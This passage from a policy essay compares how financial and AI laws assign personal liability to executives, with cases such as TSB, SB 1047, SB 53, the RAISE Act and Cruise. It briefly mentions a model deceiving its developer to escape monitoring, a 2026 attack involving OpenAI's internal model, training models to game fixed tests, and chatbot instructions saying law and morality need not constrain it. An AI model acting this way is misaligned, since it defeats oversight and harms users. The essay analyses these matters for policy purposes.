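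Later research has weakened the evidence that companies switched from accrual to real earnings management after the Act. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, replicated the original study with mixed success. They supported many of its conclusions, but found that the fall in accrual manipulation and the rise in real earnings management both depended on some study design choices. Companies also substituted one method for the other less after the Act than the original study suggested. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the switch altogether, reporting that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the new regulations. Real earnings management then stayed lower, while accrual manipulation eventually returned to its old level.

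The fall in accrual manipulation just after 2002 is the better supported finding, but it may not have lasted and is hard to attribute to the signatures. Cohen and colleagues mention that the scandals themselves brought bad publicity and legal costs, which could have made managers more careful without a new law. The Act also tightened the rules for auditors and internal controls. All listed companies were recovering from the same scandals, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Manipulation had also peaked in 2001, so a fall was likely anyway.

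Complying with the Act may even have protected some chief executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied the effects of a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from one of its key provisions. When companies announced that they had misreported their profits, the exempt ones became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive. The researchers attribute this to a certification effect, in which outsiders see a company that meets strict rules as respectable and put less pressure on it to fix problems. The exemption did not cover the officers' signatures, so the result concerns compliance in general rather than the signatures themselves. It still directly supports the concern that a company can use compliance as cover.

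Cunningham (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that Congress was overdue to reassess the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, especially section 404(b), which covers attestations about a company's internal controls. The stated aim was to make accurate financial reporting the priority again. Officers' signatures are meant to serve the same aim, but the enforcement record suggests they will do little for accuracy unless the SEC punishes more officers for false certifications.

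### Britain's list of responsibilities

Few senior bankers in Britain suffered any penalty for the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that they could plead ignorance or blame a committee's decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the Bank of England describes as a way to embed individual accountability. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

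A bank must get a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, so a regulator who finds a problem can look up who was responsible. The bank must also check every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs. This is the "certification" in the regime's name, and it has nothing to do with signing accounts. Senior managers have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. The government planned to make them prove that they had met this duty but dropped the plan before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

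A failed computer migration at the retail bank TSB shows how the duty works. When the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary would build. The data moved safely in April 2018, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, along with technology in all 550 branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB about eight months to resolve.

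Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was formally responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with the supplier, whose Spanish arm he had previously run. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the supplier wrote about two weeks before the move that it was confident the platform was ready. The letter relied partly on assurances with caveats from the supplier's own contractors, and some tests were unfinished. The regulator described parts of the letter as "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca told TSB's leaders in a single paragraph that they could rely on the letter. He did not attach it, and nobody put it in the board's papers.

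He had also seen warning signs, since the few services the bank had already launched on the new platform had all run into problems. He did not make TSB formally reassess whether the supplier could cope with the rest, or check whether the supplier had questioned its contractors' assurances.

Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the migration once, in September 2017, so he could probably have argued for a second delay. He knew about the problems, and his written assurance was part of the case for going ahead. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It only had to show that a competent person in his job would have asked for more proof, whereas a prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would have had no case against him. Other technology chiefs can learn from this to have suppliers state in writing which tests they have passed, and to show the board those statements.

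Abarca's penalty was small. The Prudential Regulation Authority set it at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It could have increased the fine to deter others but decided this was unnecessary. The fine came five years after the failure, and Abarca had left TSB in December 2019, according to City AM's report on the fine. The bank itself paid £48.65 million in fines to two regulators and £32.7 million in redress to customers, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. An ambitious manager under pressure to finish a project could reasonably fear the boss more than a fine of about a tenth of one year's income.

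Such fines are also uncommon. O'Connor called Abarca's a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual under the regime. In the best-known earlier case, regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. Parliament also created a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, but it covers only the most extreme cases.

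Britain addressed one weakness of American law. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. A firm can still pay its managers more for accepting the risk, but higher pay in advance does not remove a manager's reason to be careful, as the earlier example of the invented developer showed.

### Did the British regime make banks safer?

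When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed said that it had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, since firms have good reason to tell their supervisor that supervision works. Behaviour may still have improved, because a manager with a written list of duties knows which questions to ask and can't assume that a colleague is asking them. The regulator's power to approve or reject senior managers may also matter more than its fines, because it affects every senior appointment and doesn't require proof of wrongdoing.

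Fines, however, are weak evidence of how much risk banks take, and a survey about behaviour is hardly better. The regime was also introduced alongside higher capital requirements and other reforms after the crisis, so its separate effect on risk is hard to measure. Firms have complained about the administrative work, and in July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to cut it substantially. Cutting paperwork need not weaken the threat to senior managers, provided that their statements of responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps stay in place.

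Australia also gives named executives a set of duties, but it enforces them mainly through pay. Its Banking Executive Accountability Regime applied to the largest banks from July 2018. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. Under these rules, a company must hold back a large part of an executive's bonus for at least four years and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties. The regulator can also disqualify the executive.

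Holding back a bonus for four years has practical advantages over a fine, because the company already has the money and hidden problems have time to come to light. But the company initially decides on any reduction, and it may be lenient towards an executive who made it a lot of money. A founder who owns billions of dollars in shares would also barely notice a lost bonus.

### New England bankers and their wives' money

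In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied a form of personal liability that did not depend on a regulator for enforcement. In nineteenth-century New England, bank managers could lose much of their personal wealth if their banks failed. Under traditional marriage law, a wife's money and other movable property generally became her husband's, so his creditors could take that too. States then passed laws protecting a wife's property, which limited the liability of bankers who married afterwards but not of those already married.

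Suppose two bankers each have $20,000 and each marry a woman with $30,000. The first marries before the law, so the couple could lose all $50,000 if his bank fails. The second marries after it, so the couple could lose only his $20,000. If the two men run similar banks in the same state, under the same supervision and in the same economy, and the second takes more risks, the smaller possible loss is a likely reason.

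Koudijs and colleagues compared banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a law that reduced their liability. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their own money, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to recognise losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

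Newly married bankers were probably younger, and younger men might take more risks whatever the law. But youth alone would not explain the last result, that bankers with more protection took more risks than recently married bankers with less. Fraudulent loans and lost deposits are also hard to defend on the grounds that risky lending helps an economy grow.

In this case, the managers with more to lose admitted losses sooner, contrary to the old worry that personal liability makes people hide bad news. One explanation is that nobody punished them for the admission. They had to pay if the bank ran out of money, and hiding a bad loan would not have saved them because a bad loan usually gets worse when a bank ignores it. An officer who risks prosecution for what a report reveals has an incentive to hide bad news.

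### Which arrangement changed risk

| Arrangement | What the person could lose | What triggered the loss | Who else could bear it | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US signatures | Liberty, money and career | Proof of a false statement, rarely sought on its own | The company, for some fines and legal costs | Less accrual manipulation after 2002, from several possible causes |
| British regime | Money and career | Proof that the manager did too little | Nobody, for the fine itself | Firms' own reports of better behaviour |
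| New England bankers | Personal wealth | Failure of the bank | Nobody, once a failed bank had no money left | Safer lending, faster recognition of losses and smaller losses |

The American and British rules led firms to produce documents. Some are useful, such as a statement that settles who was supposed to supervise a supplier, but lawyers also recommend documents as legal protection. In Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite’s Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025), two defence lawyers advise companies to create "defensible documentation of oversight" and to maintain strong insurance and indemnification for their officers. They add that an officer's signed certification can help the defence.

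The evidence is strongest for the New England arrangement, partly because researchers had a better comparison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to every listed company at once, whereas New England's laws treated otherwise similar bankers differently depending on when they married. This doesn't show that the signatures did nothing. Still, there are good reasons to expect the older threat to have been stronger. It fell on people who controlled the lending, the failed bank could not reimburse them, and it took effect without an inspector finding anything. The threat behind a signature does depend on inspection, which the SEC has mostly not done, although reviews of corporate deterrence found it one of the more promising ways to make companies obey the law.

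### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An accountant who signs a set of accounts can consult detailed rules, built up over decades, on what counts as revenue, and outside auditors check the figures against bank records. AI developers have no comparable rules for what counts as a safe model, and two competent experts may disagree about whether a developer has tested enough. A signed statement that a model is safe would therefore be closer to the letter from TSB's supplier than to a set of accounts. The approach used for accounts transfers much better to statements that an inspector can check against records, like the earlier example about monitoring every internal test.

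The reasonable-steps duty has the same problem. The regulator could say that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for somebody in his position because banks had outsourcing rules and long experience of large computer projects. A head of AI testing has fewer peers to be compared with, so a regulator would have to judge that person mainly by the company's own practices.

AI developers could also respond to certification as some companies may have responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by shifting to activities the certificate doesn't cover. The developers' certificates would still be true. If an officer certifies tests on models before public release, the developer could run its riskiest experiments on models it never releases, as OpenAI was doing with its internal research model in July 2026. If the officer certifies scores on a fixed set of tests, the developer could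 train the model to do well on those tests.

The New England design is the hardest to copy. A bad loan damages the bank that made it, so a banker with money in the bank loses money too. An AI accident can hurt strangers and leave the developer's value almost untouched unless a court makes it pay. Lawmakers would have to tie executives' wealth to the harm, for instance by barring executives from selling their shares for several years and cancelling some of them after a serious incident. Even then, the founder of a successful AI developer stands to gain far more than any nineteenth-century banker could, and might risk losing everything for a chance to beat competitors.

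## Which AI rules name a person, and with what force

Governments have so far written AI rules that place much lighter burdens on individuals than tying a founder's wealth to the harm an AI system causes. In the United States, legislators removed prison penalties for officers from one bill and a duty to name senior staff from another.

This section compares the rules by whom each one names, what power that person has, what triggers liability, what the penalty is and who ends up paying it. It starts with California's Senate Bill 1047, because legislators changed several of these terms within a few weeks under pressure from the industry.

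### The signature California nearly required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent disasters such as a biological weapon that kills many people, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The bill required developers to write and follow a safety protocol and to be able to shut their models down.

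Until August 2024, the bill also required each developer to certify every year that it complied. The chief technology officer or somebody more senior had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. This was a sensible choice because a chief technology officer usually has much influence over how a company builds and tests its models, and because the company could not hand the job to a compliance manager.

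The threat of prison became one of the opposition's main themes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, spread the claim that developers risked prison merely for failing to foresee how others would misuse their products. Another critic imagined the new agency jailing people for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that honest mistakes, wrong predictions and harm done by a model are not perjury.

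Wiener was right about the law, because a perjury conviction in California requires proof that the person stated something they knew to be false. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of certifying false accounts under a similar requirement, and a technology chief who had sincerely misjudged a model would have had a much easier defence than Scrushy did.

The critics had a better argument about the wording of the certificate. The bill then required developers to have "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a disaster. It defined this as less than certainty, but experts could still disagree about whether a developer had it, and an officer might worry that a prosecutor would disagree with hindsight. Brookings mentions a related warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the perjury provision.

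### The August amendments

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. They replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" sent to the state's attorney general, and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. After the amendments, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a developer's violation caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety.

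Brookings doubts that dropping the perjury penalty made much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. The small number of Sarbanes-Oxley cases supports this view. An officer who lied in the new statement would also have faced California's ordinary civil liability for submitting false documents to the government.

The limit on civil penalties was probably the more damaging change. For the invented developer, a signature was a strong threat because inspectors could check it without waiting for an accident. Under the amended bill, a developer that ignored its own safety protocol would owe no civil penalty until something went wrong or nearly did. Anthropic had requested this change, and Brookings thought it significantly weakened the bill.

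### What the final bill still asked of senior staff

Both houses of the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. The final text named people in two ways.

First, a developer would have had to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors followed the safety protocol. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have assessed each year how the developer designated and "empowered" them. Statutes rarely require an auditor to examine an officer's power, and this requirement would have put into law much of the test for distinguishing a figurehead from an accountable officer. But the bill did not define empowerment, so a lenient auditor might have accepted a job description as proof.

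Second, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign the yearly statement, which had to assess the harm the model might do and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent it. It also had to list the documents the officer had reviewed, the tests behind the statement, and contact details for any outsiders the officer had relied on. An officer in Carlos Abarca's position at TSB would have had to identify the supplier's letter he was relying on.

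The bill also forbade developers to retaliate against employees, including corporate officers, who took certain safety concerns to the attorney general. A technology chief fired for reporting a dangerous model could therefore have gone to court. The rule would not have protected an officer who only refused to sign and told nobody outside the company.

The bill contained no penalty of its own for the officer who signed. A developer whose violation caused harm could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would always have exceeded $10 million. The developer could not shift this liability to its customers by contract.

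The signed statement would also not have covered the kind of model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The duty to submit it applied only while a model was in commercial or public use, and OpenAI did not intend to release its internal research model. The duty to designate senior personnel was broader because it began before training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that consequences for bad actors should be severe, clear and enforceable. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he objected to officers signing.

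### California's law without an officer

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

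SB 53 does not require the developer to name anybody. The framework has to describe "internal governance practices", and the developer decides what those are. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this prohibition also applies to the developer, and it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Legislators cut this maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The hypothetical developer would hardly consider a penalty of that size when deciding whether to buy a $20 million safeguard.

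SB 53 has one advantage over the final version of SB 1047, in that it lets the attorney general seek a penalty for a missing document or a broken promise before anyone is hurt. This could help create an accountable officer. If a developer promised in its framework that its head of safety could stop any test, and the chief executive then overruled that person, the developer would have broken its framework. But the law doesn't require this promise, and a developer that regretted making it could change its framework if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

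The law's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

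SB 53's whistleblower protections would normally cover a head of safety and many of the people below. They give safety staff some job security without making any of them answer for the outcome, which avoids one danger of personal liability, that a frightened officer will hide bad news. However, the law doesn't give the head of safety power to stop anything, and legislators removed contractors from the protections before it passed.

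SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a wider range of events within 72 hours, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, unless people are in imminent danger.

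### New York's vanished senior personnel

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required each large developer to have a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (October 2025), Gluck pointed out that California's law had no such requirement and suggested that New York's would make accountability clear.

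New York's requirement to name responsible people was weaker than the one in SB 1047. A developer could have met it by writing a vice-president's name in a document. No auditor would have checked whether the people named had any power, and no officer had to sign anything. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but only the developer would have paid them.

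Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that would bring it closer to California's law. The amending bill, published as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original text. The replacement dropped the duty to designate senior personnel and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 53, it requires developers to describe their internal governance practices.

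Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the law does not protect whistleblowers.

A New York developer must now name a first, second and third point of contact, whose only duty under the bill is to receive inquiries from the state. A developer that fails to file the form with these names, or files false information, can owe $1,000 a day. The contacts are useful when an agency needs an answer quickly, but the law doesn't hold them responsible for anything.

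Both versions of the act also preserve the developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a disaster. In a civil case, blaming a customer or contractor might help the developer, but blaming its own employee seldom would, since companies are generally liable for what their staff do at work.

New York could still bring back a signature requirement. The act puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge and, as Gluck notes, lets it consider additional reporting requirements. The department already requires banks and insurers to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and their security chief. It is uncertain whether its power over AI developers extends that far, and the legislature's decision to remove senior personnel from the act would be an argument that it does not.

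### Europe's detailed code

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that develops general-purpose models and breaks its duties, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California or New York. These fines are large enough to concern shareholders, but the Act does not fine a developer's officers.

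For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires somebody to sign a declaration that the system complies, giving their name and position. Organisations that use such a system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer without the authority to switch the system off would take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The Act has no separate penalty for the person who signs, although EU countries could add one in their own laws.

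The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives much more detail about power. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. One commitment in its safety chapter is to allocate responsibility for the most serious risks across the whole company. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, must take responsibility for it. An executive with no stake in those activities supports and monitors them. A board committee or another independent body oversees both, and somebody provides assurance that the system works.

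The code also commits the developer to giving these people enough staff, money, computing power and information, which are most of what separates an accountable officer from a figurehead. Making the head of research an owner of the risk is particularly useful, because companies in other industries tended to blame a safety specialist for decisions made by the people who ran the business.

But the code has no personal penalty, so any consequence for an executive who neglects the job is up to the employer. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company outside the code still has to comply with the Act, but it can organise its responsibilities differently. The European Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which gives signatories some financial reason to keep them.

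### Personal fines in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services do not name a responsible officer. Regulators penalize violations under older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, all of which allow fines on the managers directly responsible as well as on the company. Under the 2021 personal information law, an individual can be fined up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, and barred from senior posts for a time. The cybersecurity law, which China made stricter from January 2026, has the same maximum fine for individuals in the most serious cases.

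These laws also make companies designate people in advance. A network operator needs someone responsible for cybersecurity, and a company that handles a lot of personal information needs a data protection officer. But the regulator can also punish the executives above them. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan for breaches of all three laws, and fined the chairman and chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each.

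The two personal fines were tiny compared with the wealth of a successful founder, and Didi's fine was 4,000 times as large as both combined. The possible ban from management is a more serious threat. The generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a developer testing an unreleased model, although the cybersecurity law still could.

### Britain's nominated individual

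Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company that answers for how a self-driving vehicle drives to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the authorities. If the company withholds safety information, or gives false or misleading safety information, the nominated individual can be guilty of a crime as well as the company. The individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A senior manager who consented to or connived at the offence can also be guilty.

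The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence, where the deception is linked to a death or serious injury.

An advantage of this rule is that the nominated individual is responsible for information, which they can check against records even if they don't control the engineering. The duty also doesn't depend on a settled idea of what a safe vehicle is, and the offence for senior managers makes it harder for a chief executive to have someone else lie for them. The rule's weakness is that the nominated individual commits no crime if the company honestly reports that its vehicle is dangerous. The regulator then has to act, which it can do by suspending the vehicle's authorisation.

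The Act also generally protects the person in the driving seat of an authorised vehicle from prosecution for how it drives while it is driving itself. This would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because Uber's car was still being tested and her job was to supervise it. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027, so the rule on nominated individuals has no enforcement record yet.

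An AI developer could have a similar officer, responsible for what the company tells regulators about its tests and incidents. OpenAI's timeline for July 2026 suggests this might help, because the company's teams knew different parts of what had happened and nobody had put them together.

### Congress and the White House

Proposals in Congress to punish executives have covered large companies in general or their handling of data. Senator Ron Wyden's Mind Your Own Business Act, first introduced in 2019, would have made chief executives of large companies certify yearly reports on data protection, with up to 20 years in prison for an intentionally false certification. The bill also covered automated decision systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act, also from 2019, would have made executives of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue criminally liable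 for negligence when the company broke the law in ways that harmed large numbers of people. Neither bill passed. Among more recent proposals, Florida's would punish the company, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill could apply to an individual only through its definition of who controls a developer.

The federal government's main response to the incidents of 2026 is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should have controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them independently, and an independent board committee to receive all reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

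The individuals who signed the accord include Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. They have real power over their companies, unlike the people most of the laws reach. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and nobody who signed it accepted a penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

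On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

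The board committee may be the most valuable part. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking started. An auditor who reports to independent directors can bypass such executives. This would work less well where a founder can replace the directors, as Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls most of the votes.

The accord might also gain some legal force by accident. If a developer falsely announced that an auditor was monitoring all its models, a regulator or investor might sue it for deception, as the SEC sued SolarWinds over its security statement. More precise announcements would make such a suit easier.

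### The rules side by side

The strongest personal penalties and the best provisions for giving people power appear in different rules. Under Britain's law, people can go to prison for offences involving information, while Europe's code calls for executives to be given resources but sets no personal penalties for them. The final version of SB 1047 came closest to combining a powerful signatory with an outside check of other senior staff's power, but legislators had by then removed the personal penalty.

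| Rule | Who is named | Their power | What triggers liability | Penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before August 2024 (amended) | Chief technology officer or above | Usually considerable | Knowingly false certificate | Prison for perjury | The officer |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | The same signatory, plus designated senior personnel | Auditor assesses whether senior personnel are empowered | Violation that causes harm or imminent risk | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | The company |
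| SB 53 (law) | Nobody | None required | Missing document, false statement, unreported incident or breach of own framework | Up to $1m per violation | The company |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced) | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Unspecified | Breach of the developer's duties | Up to $10m, then $30m | The company |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text (from January 2027) | Three points of contact | Receiving inquiries | Much the same as SB 53, plus failure to file a disclosure form | Up to $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for filing failures | The company |
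| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (law) | Nobody | None required | Intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | The company |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Executives who own and monitor the risk, and a board-level overseer | Staff, money, computing power and information | Nothing for individuals | None of its own | Nobody |
| Chinese data and cybersecurity laws | Designated officers and the managers directly responsible | Varies | Violation by the company | Personal fines up to 1m yuan; possible ban from senior posts | The individual, though the company might repay a fine |
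| UK Automated Vehicles Act (not yet fully in force) | Nominated individual | Responsibility for safety information | False or withheld safety information | Prison or a fine | The individual |
| Mind Your Own Business Act (not passed) | Chief executive | Extensive | Knowingly false yearly report | Up to 20 years in prison | The chief executive |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nobody, though company leaders signed it | None required | Nothing | None | Nobody |

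## How AI developers have acted when they or their people were blamed

Hardly anyone has yet used an AI rule that makes a named person responsible, so the evidence about AI developers comes from cases under older laws. Since 2023, regulators, prosecutors and bereaved families have brought cases against several companies that build or run AI systems. In some cases they blamed only the company, and in others they also sued its leaders or sent its developers to prison. The order of events matters in each case because a company can't have responded to a threat that came later, although it may have anticipated it.

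### Cruise lost its permit and its executives lost their jobs

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about six metres. The next day Cruise sent the federal road-safety regulator a crash report that left out the dragging.

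California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. Two days later it stopped running driverless cars throughout the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision. Kyle Vogt, its founder and chief executive, resigned on 19 November. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer, and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

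A law firm that investigated for Cruise found no evidence that staff had meant to mislead regulators, but criticised poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards officials. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. Prosecutors charged no executives, and Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, about 0.014% of the $3.5 billion it lost in 2023.

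Cruise grounded its cars before any executive had left, and none faced a charge at the time, so personal punishment can't explain its most careful decision. It stopped in California because it lost its permit there. It could still legally drive elsewhere, so the most likely reasons it stopped in those places too are bad publicity and the fear of losing other permits.

The executives lost their jobs because General Motors could see the damage and had the power to replace them. This fits Slabe's argument that punishing a company already puts its officers' careers at risk. But that risk depends on someone above the chief executive being able to act. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 but reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

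A named officer might still have helped with the crash report. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act holds a nominated individual responsible for this kind of failure, and someone in that role would have had a strong reason to compare the report with the car's video before sending it.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. The year Cruise lost after the crash presumably made both problems worse, but the fine was too small to have mattered much.

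### Character.AI's founders had already left

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, alleging that they had released a product without adequate protection for children. Character.AI denied liability and argued that free-speech law protected what its chatbots wrote, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground.

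Character.AI announced new safeguards in the week of Garcia's suit, including a notice to users who had been chatting for an hour. Two more families sued in December 2024, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025, a year after the first suit, it announced its most costly change, which was to bar anyone under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots from late November.

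Fear of personal liability is a poor explanation for these changes. Shazeer and De Freitas had moved to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, so neither was running the company when it made them. Their successors might have worried about being sued next, but they also had other reasons to act. By October 2025, several families were suing the company, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors. The company itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of these pressures from the effect of naming the founders.

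Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. In October Character.AI announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from Google's 2024 deal with the company. A suit against a founder can therefore reach money that has left the business, which matters when the company can no longer pay its victims.

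The threat of a lawsuit would have been most useful earlier, when the founders were deciding whether to let children use their product. But Garcia's suit was among the first of its kind, so they had little reason to expect one.

### Alien Chat's developers went to prison

Chinese authorities went much further against individuals in the case of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot with 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid for it. Police arrested its two developers in April 2024. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

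The court had good evidence of what the developers intended. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, they had written standing instructions for the chatbot that allowed explicit sexual content and told it that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. The court examined 12,495 segments of chat from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene. The developers reviewed the characters' backgrounds but not the conversations.

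The defence argues that the instructions were meant to make conversations livelier, and that the foreign models behind the app tended to produce explicit replies anyway. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on what caused the obscene content, and the appeal was still pending in early 2026. Yan Erpeng, a law professor, objects to punishing the developers as helpers when the users face no charge.

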